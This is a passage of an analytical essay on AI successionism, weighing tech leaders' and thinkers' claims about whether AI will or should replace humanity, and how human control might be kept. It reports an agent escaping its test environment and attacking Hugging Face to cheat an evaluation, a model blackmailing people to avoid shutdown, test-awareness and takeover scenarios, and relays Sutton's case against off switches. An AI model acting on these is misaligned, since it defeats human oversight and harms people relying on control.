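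Amodei objects to how AI's builders see themselves. He seldom discusses AI's benefits, partly because he wants to avoid grandiosity. He dislikes it when company leaders talk as though their mission were to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to view companies as shaping the world unilaterally or to see practical goals in religious terms. A founder who thinks of himself as a prophet has an excuse for ignoring everybody else, because a prophet takes orders from God and doesn't need the public's permission.

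Amodei doesn't always take his own advice. He ends *The Adolescence of Technology* by imagining thousands of planets on which a species learns to "shape sand into machines that think" and either passes the test or destroys itself. That is as cosmic as anything in Kurzweil, although Amodei sets the test for humanity as a whole and gives Anthropic no special part in it. Continuations' *Machina Deus* goes further and argues that his earlier essay, for all its numbers and footnotes, expresses a longing to submit to a god. The evidence for that longing is thin, because Amodei spends much of the essay on cures for disease, which people can want without wanting a god to rule them.

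Suleyman changed his metaphor more sharply than anyone else. In a TED talk in April 2024, he said that AI was best understood as "something like a new digital species", though he asked the audience not to take this too literally, and he predicted that people would come to see AIs as companions. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, the version of his essay published by Project Syndicate in November 2025, he wrote that superintelligence "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity", which would make the new species a domesticated one. In about eighteen months, he moved from a position close to old Rossum's, who wanted to make a man, to one close to young Rossum's, who wanted to make a worker.

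Sutton would call the second position slavery. The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?* proposes a middle position, with people as AI's stewards rather than its masters or slaves. Stewards have duties towards what they look after, so this position allows that AIs may matter morally. It still assumes that humans will be strong enough to look after them.

### What would people do all day?

Zuckerberg accuses unnamed rivals of wanting to automate all valuable work centrally, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". In his own version, people spend less time on productivity software and more on creating and connecting, helped by glasses that capture what they see and hear. He doesn't explain how they would earn a living. If a worker's personal superintelligence can do the job, the employer can presumably rent one instead of paying the worker.

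Amodei takes the problem more seriously. He expects people to keep jobs for a while because of comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. An AI that is ten times better than a person at research and twice as good at gardening might do research all day and leave the gardening to the person. But if AIs become thousands of times more productive than people, even a tiny cost of dealing with a human could outweigh the benefit of the trade. In the end, he writes, "AI will be able to do everything", and the taxes and other remedies he proposes are ways to gain time.

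He then lists some arrangements that might come next, including a large basic income. In another, AI systems run a capitalist economy and give humans resources based on what the AIs judge worth rewarding, a judgment "ultimately derived from human values". He doesn't recommend this and says that all the options have "tons of possible problems". Still, in the same essay where he warned against prophets, he raises the possibility of machines deciding who gets what, which is close to the dole that Zuckerberg describes.

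Even before then, the AI is often the senior partner. Amodei imagines it as a "virtual biologist" that might tell people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. "Tool" doesn't describe that arrangement very well, though many people would accept it if it cured cancer.

Amodei worries less about meaning than about money. He enjoys swimming, video games and cycling up mountains, and doesn't mind that somebody is better at them. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people will be far too busy to worry about meaning. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicts that humans will spend a long time rebuilding all their institutions, from think tanks to film studios, and will be exhausted by a surplus of meaning. He allows that they might sit around playing the flute and petting sheep "in some very distant future".

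Cowen also gives the best reason to expect a gentle transition, which is that people adopt new technology slowly. America took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. He expects AI to take less time, but much longer than the year or two that some people he knows at Anthropic predict. Altman and Pachocki instead use electricity to show how a new technology can relieve people of chores and then lengthen their lives. The comparison fails at the most important point because AI, unlike electricity, could do research into improving itself.

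### Who could slow it down?

OpenAI plans to build a system that does that kind of research. Altman and Pachocki write that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control", and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. Yet the first of their three goals is an automated AI researcher, and they expect AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working with its human staff.

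This is close to the master automator, except that people are still involved. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a hard research problem, so humans will need AI's help to solve it in time. Good had the same hope in 1965, and it raises the same doubt about whether to trust the machine's advice.

The two men also want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, which is a more definite proposal than Altman's 2017 call for worldwide coordination. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) added that "key decisions about AI" should come from democratic processes and not only from AI laboratories. Whether to automate AI research is surely one of these decisions, but OpenAI's executives announced automation as a company goal.

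About six weeks after the June plan appeared, an agent running on two of OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, didn't think this showed an independent intelligence, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. That is fair, but OpenAI had still failed to contain the agent, even though the company could stop it after noticing the escape.

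Amodei is franker than the others about how little he thinks anyone can do. He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He would deny advanced chips to autocracies, which might give democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to proceed carefully. He also supports laws that make AI companies disclose what they find in their models. He admits that staying ahead and being careful conflict, since a democracy that takes too much care could lose its lead.

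Suleyman is the only one of the four who offers to give up some capability. He wants superintelligence for particular domains, and argues against a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself". Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quotes Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". In a later interview, he said Microsoft would withhold superintelligence until the company could prove that people control it, according to Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*.

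### Would superior beings keep us?

Torres argues that the milder versions would lead to the same outcome as the grandiose ones. In the October 2026 essay on successionism, Torres divides the usual Silicon Valley programme into two steps: create a superior posthuman species or become one, then let it replace humanity. People who accept the first step but reject the second believe in coexistence, which Torres finds "totally implausible". Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would be obsolete in science, politics and the economy. Torres expects that humans would not last long after that, because they would still be using finite resources that posthumans could put to what they considered better uses.

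Torres is writing about posthumans descended from humans, but the argument applies at least as well to an AI built from scratch, which would have less reason to feel kinship with humans.

The weak point is the assumption that superior beings would keep inferior ones only if they were useful. People look after elderly parents and spend money on pandas. They have also driven many species to extinction because they wanted the land, without disliking the animals. Our fate would depend mostly on what the superior beings cared about. Keeping humans alive might cost them almost nothing in an economy as rich as Amodei expects. But if they competed with one another, those that spent nothing on humans would have a slight advantage.

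So coexistence could work, but only as long as somebody stronger wanted it to. Altman believed something similar in 2017. His argument about conflict between two species closely resembles Torres's, except that he offers the merge as a way out. Torres doubts that most people could merge, because the owners of the computers would choose who got in. Altman now promises "a personal AGI" to everyone on Earth. Torres overstates the case against him by claiming that Altman's own best-case scenario is for us to be enslaved and then eliminated. In *The Merge*, the best case is a team whose members all care about one another.

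Altman and Suleyman could give a better reply by rejecting the first step. If AI remains a tool, it has no use of its own for our land, and we have no superior species to coexist with. This reply works only if a machine can do most of the world's thinking while all its aims still come from people. Amodei would like this to be true, but he describes evidence that we shouldn't take it for granted. In a laboratory experiment, Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown. Models from other companies often did the same. Another version of Claude detected that researchers were testing it, so good behaviour in a test may not prove much. These situations were artificial, and Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power. But he thinks a "country" of such machines would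 have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

### Resigned to a kind ruler

The resigned engineer whom Teslo met in San Francisco thought that nobody could stop superintelligence any more, but he wasn't defending a philosophy. She was struck by how casually he predicted rule by a benevolent AI, as if he were stating "a banal fact about tides".

Teslo writes that many people in the city see such a handover as one of the better outcomes. Her evidence that many do is the impression of someone who had lived there for three weeks, but some people defend the idea under their own names. She quotes the essayist Scott Alexander. If people had first satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would let it choose humanity's direction, perhaps by telling it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anybody could be sure the AI was benevolent, and when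 the rest of humanity would get to consent.

A domesticated AI could also end up in control, without anyone choosing that outcome. If its advice is nearly always better than a minister's or a manager's, those who overrule it will tend to lose elections and customers to those who don't. In Tegmark's story, the Omega Team stayed formally in charge of Prometheus while following its plans. Altman and Pachocki hope people will go on deciding what is worth doing, but that role might become a formality, like a constitutional monarch's signing of laws.

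Amodei sees this danger and counts it as a failure. He describes AI systems that "puppet" people by telling them exactly what to do and say, leaving them with lives that are good in a sense but lack freedom and any pride in accomplishment. This supports his statement that he doesn't favour handover, whatever Williams infers from his other writing. Alexander might answer that a truly benevolent ruler would leave people their freedom. The two men still disagree, because Amodei wants people to keep directing their own lives and Alexander would trust the AI to decide how much they should.

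### Promises that would cost something

A promise of human control means more if outsiders can tell when a company has broken it, and if keeping it requires the company to give something up. By that standard, most differences in vocabulary matter very little. OpenAI can call its product a descendant, a brain or a tool without changing any code, and a company that wants customers and friendly regulators has obvious reasons to choose "tool".

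Suleyman's position has the most substance. A superintelligence that works only in medicine could not take over AI research, so building it would avoid the self-improvement that makes succession likely. Microsoft's draft code puts some of this into rules. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An outsider could test both requirements, and a model that gives up more often would be harder to sell. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is supposed to guide development only from 2027. Microsoft would also judge its own proof of control, and no company can promise anything "forever".

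Anthropic has backed its words with some action by supporting laws in California and New York that require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The laws passed and bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Disclosure would help the public see that a company was losing control of its models, but wouldn't alone restore that control. Amodei's call for limits on chip exports is a smaller sacrifice for him, since the limits mainly hold back foreign competitors.

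OpenAI's commitments are less definite. Altman and Pachocki want the world to be able to slow AI "when needed", but they don't say when that would be, and the organisation that would decide doesn't exist. Altman's principles also include adaptability, which lets OpenAI change the other principles as long as it explains why. That is sensible in a field that changes every few months, but it makes the principles weak guarantees. Altman also promises wide access, which suits OpenAI's business of selling it. That promise is firmer because anyone can see whether OpenAI keeps it.

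Zuckerberg's promise to share was in doubt from the start, because he wrote in the same letter that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", meaning which models others can download and run themselves. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a possible sign of retreat. Safety is a good reason for such care, but Meta could limit or withdraw the power of anyone whose superintelligence runs on its computers.

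The domesticated versions also treat a loss of human control as a failure, though this position has not yet required any sacrifice from the leaders who hold it. Sutton tells people not to resist succession, and Faggella would hand the future to an AI that deserved it. If humans lost control, Altman, Amodei and Suleyman would have failed by standards they set in public, and other people could hold them to those standards while there was still time to act. The time available depends less on these leaders' intentions than on how much people still do for themselves. A model's willingness to be shut down doesn't help a hospital that can't run without it, which is roughly the kind of dependence Butler warned about in 1863.

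## Is succession inevitable?

Any leader who promises to keep humans in charge is promising the impossible if Richard Sutton is right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview of September 2025, got him to lay out his reasons in four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
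3. They won't stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is "sort of inevitable", either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. His conclusion would hold even if the successors were augmented people rather than machines. He also acknowledged that some possible outcomes would be bad. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument.

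An argument that succession is inevitable has to meet a high standard, because small doubts about each step add up. If each of the four steps had a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them were true would be about 66 percent. That would be a striking forecast, but it would leave about one chance in three that succession doesn't happen this way.

### Has an agreement ever held a technology back?

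Sutton is right that no one governs the world, but his argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence without a world government. Countries that disagree about most things can still agree to limit one danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms treaties.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). That November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen,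 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). So far, the two countries have shown some willingness to coordinate but hardly any ability to enforce a limit.

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil use history to argue against such limits. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil think that efforts to prevent a technology fail whenever it gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, and their main example is nuclear weapons.

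Nuclear weapons are a mixed example, though. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and alliances persuaded many governments to do without such a powerful weapon. This is only partly reassuring, because the world has so far survived nine countries having nuclear weapons, but a single country with a superintelligence might be enough to bring about succession.

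Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that a country would need decades or centuries to gain much from it, so nobody has been strongly tempted. That seems right, and it suggests that AI will be harder to restrain, because its gains come almost at once. But the largest AI systems need enormous data centres and specialised chips, which are harder to hide than encryption software. A limit on AI might hold for as long as that remains true.

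Sutton doesn't want such a limit. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 speech in which he objected to calls for a pause, for limits on computing power, and for aligning AI with people's goals. He told an audience in Singapore that central authorities might abuse their power and become authoritarian, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). This worry is serious, but it is a reason for people not to coordinate rather than evidence that they can't, which his argument needs.

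### Reaching the human level and going past it

The claim that researchers will work out intelligence is probably the safest of the four, since Sutton sets no deadline. He said in Singapore that he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. Some people building AI expect much faster progress. In July 2026, staff at the leading laboratories signed a statement saying that the laboratories "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, printed the text in his newsletter.

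Succession may not require anyone to understand intelligence. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding it, and engineers now train neural networks that they can only partly explain. Sutton told Patel that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the wrong starting point because they imitate what people say and don't learn from experience. Even if he is wrong about that, he could still be right that someone will build AI capable of succeeding humanity.

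AI development has no natural stopping place at the human level, so people would have to stop it on purpose. Patel gave the example of AlphaGo, which could beat any human at the board game Go but lost every time to its successor, AlphaZero. Even a machine exactly as clever as a person would become more than human as soon as its owner ran a million copies.

By the summer of 2026, many of the people building AI were asking for the means to stop. Anthropic wrote in June that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily stop AI development, whereas OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as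 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools, which they said the world "lacks".

Governments already have some blunt tools for controlling AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Blocking a release doesn't stop a company from building something stronger in private, but the US government was able to interrupt two of the leading developers.

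Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would keep today's safe applications available but halt dangerous advances until development could continue without risks such as human extinction. Sutton could answer that any halt will end one day. But if "inevitable" means only that superintelligence will arrive sometime in the next thousand years, his claim is almost impossible to refute and gives little guidance to anyone alive now. Even a fifty-year halt would give people time to learn how to control superintelligence.

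### Does the cleverest party end up in charge?

Human societies are poor evidence for Sutton's claim that power goes to the most intelligent. Presidents and generals control nuclear weapons, rather than the physicists who understand them best. Sutton himself told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs. This is also true of most of the cleverest people.

A comparison between species supports his argument better. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, yet their survival depends on what humans decide, and differences in intelligence surely have a lot to do with that. But chimpanzees never owned the first humans, whereas an AI starts out running on a company's chips, and if it invents a drug, the company gets the patent and the money. Greater intelligence could then give the owners more power, while the AI has no more control than a brilliant employee without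 shares or a bank account.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, raised a related objection in response to a talk by Sutton. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he agreed with much of the talk but objected to equating intelligence with dominance and power. Ecology has many relationships besides dominance, and he thought Sutton's own ecological view of technology fit poorly with a ranking of who rules whom.

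Sutton's definition of intelligence gives him a partial answer. He uses the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition, which is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Money, energy and influence help with almost any goal, so something very good at achieving goals will tend to acquire them. But by the same definition, a system without goals isn't intelligent, however well it answers questions. Succession would then depend on people deciding to build machines that pursue their own goals. This isn't much comfort, since companies are choosing to build AI agents now.

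Ownership may also weaken as competition pushes owners to leave more decisions to the machine. Or a machine might take what nobody gave it, as OpenAI's escaped agent did on a small scale. These are good reasons to expect AI to gain power if people do nothing about it, but they don't make that outcome inevitable, because people can still change what an AI may own and which decisions need a human signature. This seems the least certain of Sutton's four steps.

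### From replication to design

Sutton also places succession in a much longer history, as the latest of four great stages of the universe. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed things. He calls humans, animals and plants "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People have children, for instance, without knowing how a child's intelligence works. Designers understand what they make, he says, so they can change it in different ways and at different speeds. Once people design AIs that can design other AIs, replication may no longer be necessary. He thinks people should be proud to have started this shift.

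The story is appealing as a description but works less well as a forecast. People do change machines faster than evolution changes animals. But planets did not replace stars, and life did not replace planets, so the arrival of designed minds is not by itself a reason to think that the replicators will be replaced.

Sutton's favourite kind of AI also doesn't fit the story well. He wants machines that learn from their own experience for as long as they run. People would design the learning method, but what such a machine came to know and do would depend on its history, and its makers might understand it no better than parents understand a teenager. Replication would also continue, since software is very easy to copy. Earlier in the same interview, Sutton imagined an AI that spawns copies of itself, sends them off to study Indonesia or a new game, and then tries to absorb what they have learned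 without picking up a virus or a hidden goal.

### Verdon's argument from physics

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, bases his view of history's direction on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. He starts from a sound rule that the chemist Gavin Crooks proved in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation* (1999), which describes how much more likely a process is than its reverse.

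His example is a gas in a cylinder whose walls let heat through to surroundings at a constant temperature. The gas starts in equilibrium, meaning that it has settled down completely. A piston then moves inwards at a steady rate and compresses it. In the reverse process, the gas starts in equilibrium at the smaller volume and the piston moves out at the same rate. Because the molecules jostle at random, the piston does a slightly different amount of work each time. In the form that the review *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) gives, the Crooks relation is

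P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

- W is the work that the piston does on the gas in one run.
- P_F(W) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that a forward run takes that much work.
- P_R(−W) is the corresponding probability that a reverse run takes minus that much, which means that the gas gives W back to the piston.
- ΔF is the change in the gas's free energy between the two equilibrium states. It equals the work that the compression would take if the piston moved infinitely slowly.
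- T is the temperature of the surroundings, measured from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplied together, they give the rough energy of random molecular motion.
- exp[x] means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

W − ΔF is the work that the process wastes. If it is zero, the ratio is 1, and a compression that takes work W is as likely as an expansion that gives all of W back. If it is 5kT, the ratio is e⁵, so the compression is about 148 times as likely as the expansion. If it is 10kT, the ratio is about 22,000.

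Crooks proves the relation by comparing each path the molecules can take with the same path run backward. The forward path is more likely by a factor of exp[heat released / kT]. When he also accounts for the probabilities of the starting positions, the heat in that expression becomes W − ΔF. Since 5kT at room temperature is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, reversals are noticeable only in very small systems. Researchers have used the relation to measure the free energy of single RNA molecules as they fold, according to *The Crooks relation and its connection to the detailed balance principle* (2010).

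The physicist Jeremy England extended this reasoning to self-organising matter, in work including *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). He considers many particles in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature, while an outside source such as light or shaking feeds energy in. A burst of energy can push the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then lose that energy as heat, they don't have enough left to go back. As these changes accumulate, the matter can come to look well adapted to its energy source. England calls this dissipative adaptation and offered it as a hypothesis for experimenters to test in particular systems.

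In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, presents succession as a law of history. He writes that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy, a measure of disorder. He treats evolution as a special case of this principle and intelligence as a faster version of it. He also counts capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. He concludes that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and help intelligence move into non-biological forms so that it can spread to the stars.

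### Where the physics stops

The Crooks relation compares a process with its reverse. In the example, it shows that a wasteful compression is 148 times as likely as the corresponding expansion. It doesn't compare two different futures, so it can't show whether anyone will compress the gas, or whether a planet full of algae is more likely than a planet full of computers.

England does compare different outcomes, but wasted energy is only one factor in his equation. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique of the e/acc argument, lists four factors. Other things being equal, an arrangement is likelier if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the particles can move into and out of it more easily, if reaching it dissipates more work on average, and if that amount varies less from one path to another. But other things are seldom equal. Mercury receives roughly as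 much total sunlight as Earth and turns it into heat just as thoroughly, yet nothing lives there. England himself accepts that driving a system hard with outside energy sometimes leaves it in pieces.

The theory also requires surroundings and an outside source of energy. Earth has both, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the theory doesn't apply to it. Even if the universe did favour whatever makes the most entropy, life would be a poor candidate, because black holes contain vastly more entropy than all the stars. According to a calculation in the same critique, dropping a supply of nutrients into a black hole as heavy as a star would create more entropy than feeding it to any number of generations of bacteria.

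These equations have no term for intelligence, and measuring only W, ΔF and T would not show whether a system is intelligent. A forest fire, for example, turns free energy into heat very quickly without thinking. Verdon argues separately that intelligent things are better at finding energy. This is sometimes true, but it is an argument about competition and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce well, whether or not they are intelligent, and for most of Earth's history the most successful have been bacteria.

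Even if the physical tendency were real, it would not follow that people should advance it. A large share of all infants died of natural causes until medicine intervened, and nobody thinks that doctors should have let this continue. The critique adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall. If building successors were just as unavoidable, e/acc would have no need to ask people to hurry.

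### Inventions that arrive twice

Barnett and colleagues argue from economics and the history of invention, rather than cosmic physics, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

Their best evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to extract aluminium with an electric current. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single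 discoveries needed explaining. Whole societies also develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, although the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years.

They then apply this to work, arguing that somebody will build machines that replace people because those machines will outcompete tools that assist workers. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This is a forecast about jobs, and an economy without human workers could still have human rulers. But it supports Sutton's view that researchers won't stop, and the people in such an economy would have lost one of their main sources of bargaining power.

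Luke Drago answers Barnett and colleagues point by point in *Technocalvinism*, a title that compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Governments also changed the course of energy technology by subsidising renewables long before they could compete with coal. Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of retreating from a claim about all technologies to a claim about those that give a decisive advantage, and of then treating anything people declined to build as not decisive.

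The charge that Barnett and colleagues' claim can't be tested is a little unfair, since they have said in advance that AI is the decisive case. If countries agreed to stop short of full automation and kept to it for a century, the claim would be wrong. But their list of things that were invented twice leaves out everything that nobody invented, so it can't show how often societies pass something up. Parallel invention also shows mainly that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would still have had cheap aluminium through Héroult. But both men lived in countries that allowed the work and rewarded it. An international agreement would change the rules for every inventor at once, rather than remove just one.

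So the argument is strong against a lone engineer who thinks that resigning will stop AI, but much weaker against governments acting together. Drago also points out that Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". The company could say that it only wants to bring the date forward, but then it accepts that people's choices affect the date, and a later date might give people time to learn to control the machines.

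### Supposing that it is certain

Even if succession were certain, it could still be bad. The Sun will slowly brighten until Earth is too hot for life, probably in about a billion years. Few forecasts are safer, but nobody calls this good news or proposes to speed it up.

Even if succession were certain, much about it would still be undecided. Patel told Sutton that a Russian in the 1900s might have been right to want change, but should have asked what kind before joining the Bolsheviks. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes a common shift from the claim that some form of succession may happen, and may even be desirable, to the bolder claim that whatever form arises without intervention will be good. Sutton's four steps support only the claim that succession will happen. They leave open whether the successor is a machine or an altered human, whether it comes in ten years or five hundred,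 and what happens to the people alive at the time.

Sutton accepted part of this. He agreed that people should try to make the future good, and he said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". He called this a very important point, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. Succession isn't inevitable if people can refuse it. Otherwise it isn't voluntary, and the most anyone could offer them is some say in how it happens.

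Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation will come, but they seem to recognise that inevitability isn't enough to justify it, because they argue separately that it is desirable. They say it could bring material abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, and an end to chronic pain. If they are right about the cures, that would be a reason to hurry even if automation were not inevitable.

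## Would it be good for a superior AI to replace us?

Larry Page and Elon Musk may have been imagining different kinds of AI when they argued by the fire pit. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander tells two stories about the far future. In one, AIs resemble people but are smarter. Some humans merge with them, and together they settle the galaxy, where they make art we couldn't understand, argue about politics and remember us fondly. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, and it destroys every record of human history because the records contain useful atoms. Alexander had thought the gap between Page's values and Musk's was unbridgeable, but he realized he could side with either man depending on the story.

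Hardly anyone defends replacing humanity with an AI that pursues a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The arguments for succession concern an AI that is better than us in some way that matters. Some critics would oppose even that successor if everyone alive had voted for it, while others mainly object that nobody has asked people whether they want to be replaced.

### The mind and its material

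By Tegmark's account in *Life 3.0*, Page called Musk a speciesist for treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon rather than carbon. Spelled out, the complaint becomes an argument:

1. A being matters morally because of its mind, which lets it feel, think and care how its life goes.
2. Neither its species nor its material makes any difference in itself.
3. A future AI could have a mind as rich as a human one, or richer.
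4. So anyone who resists succession merely because the successor isn't human is acting on a prejudice, much as a racist does.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that a given amount of pain is equally bad whoever feels it. The premise that a mind's worth doesn't depend on its material is also hard to deny. If surgeons replaced a patient's failing neurons with chips and she kept all her feelings and memories, her family wouldn't think she was worth less.

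What a mind is made of may still matter indirectly. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely along AI's current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. A successionist could accept all of this and still want AI to replace us once it is more lifelike.

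A better reply is that even if the AI has a rich mind, Singer's principle requires equal consideration, not replacement. If pigs turned out to matter as much as people, farmers would have to stop slaughtering them, but people wouldn't have to give up their homes to them. Similarly, an AI with a mind like ours would have a claim not to be tormented or deleted, and humans would keep the claims they already have.

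The argument supports replacement only if we also assume that a greater mind may rightly displace a lesser one. People reject this assumption among themselves; a brilliant surgeon, for example, has no right to a slow learner's kidneys. David A. Price, whose essay on the AI industry's "cheerful apocalyptics" Landymore summarised, accuses successionists of reviving the doctrine that might makes right, with intelligence in place of strength.

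Successionists can answer that they want AI to inherit the world from us, not conquer it. They can argue that nobody has a right to a future full of their own kind, just as the Victorians had no right to insist that we share their religion. This seems fair when applied to the distant future, but it doesn't justify replacing people who are still alive when the machines take over.

### Children without an off switch

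Sutton's question about whether any parent would want a button to turn a child off contains a different argument. He inherited the family metaphor from Moravec's "mind children", but the button makes it an argument about control:

1. AIs are humanity's children, since we bring them into being and they learn from us.
2. Good parents don't keep the power to switch their children off, and they are glad when their children surpass them.
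3. So we shouldn't keep that power over AIs, and we should be glad when they surpass us.

This version of the argument doesn't require an AI to count for more than a person. It also rests on the fact that every generation hands the world to people whose values it can't control. A medieval bishop might dislike modern Europe about as much as he would dislike a Europe run by robots. Anyone who accepts such changes in values from human descendants needs a reason to reject them from machines.

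The best reason is that parents know a lot about a child in advance. Nearly all children want affection, feel pain and get tired, and for their first fifteen years or so they are weaker than the adults around them. No child can make a million copies of itself overnight. Parents can do without an off switch because a toddler can't do much damage, and by the time it can, police, courts and other adults can restrain it. Society does keep some drastic powers over adults who turn violent.

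The law also limits inheritance, and in many countries someone who murders a parent can't inherit from them. Sutton has acknowledged that AI could displace us from existence, and it would be hard to call a child's upbringing successful if the child did that to its parents.

If AIs really are children, much of what the AI industry does is monstrous, because companies sell access to AIs by the month and delete old ones when better ones arrive, and no parent may treat a child that way. Sutton, who compares control of AI to slavery, might accept this conclusion. It is more awkward for people who call AIs our children while running companies that sell and delete them.

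Sutton could answer that lifelong control is bad parenting too, and that a grown child who has shown good judgment for years deserves to be free of it. That seems right, but the argument supports trusting AIs as they earn it over time, and it assumes the child had an upbringing. Parents work hard to pass on their values, whereas Sutton objects to aligning AI with people's goals. Alexander ends his essay on this point, arguing that making a successor species we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate.

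### The flame and the torch

Faggella's argument for a worthy successor is the most ambitious, because it would make succession a moral goal rather than something people merely have no right to resist. Put together from his talks and interviews, it runs roughly like this:

1. Consciousness is the most precious thing we know of, a flame that matters more than whoever carries it.
2. Human experience is far richer than that of the simpler creatures we came from, and there could be minds whose experience is as far above ours.
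3. Humanity can't reach those heights as it is, and it won't last for ever in any case.
4. So our great moral aim should be to create such a mind and, once it exists, to let it direct the future.

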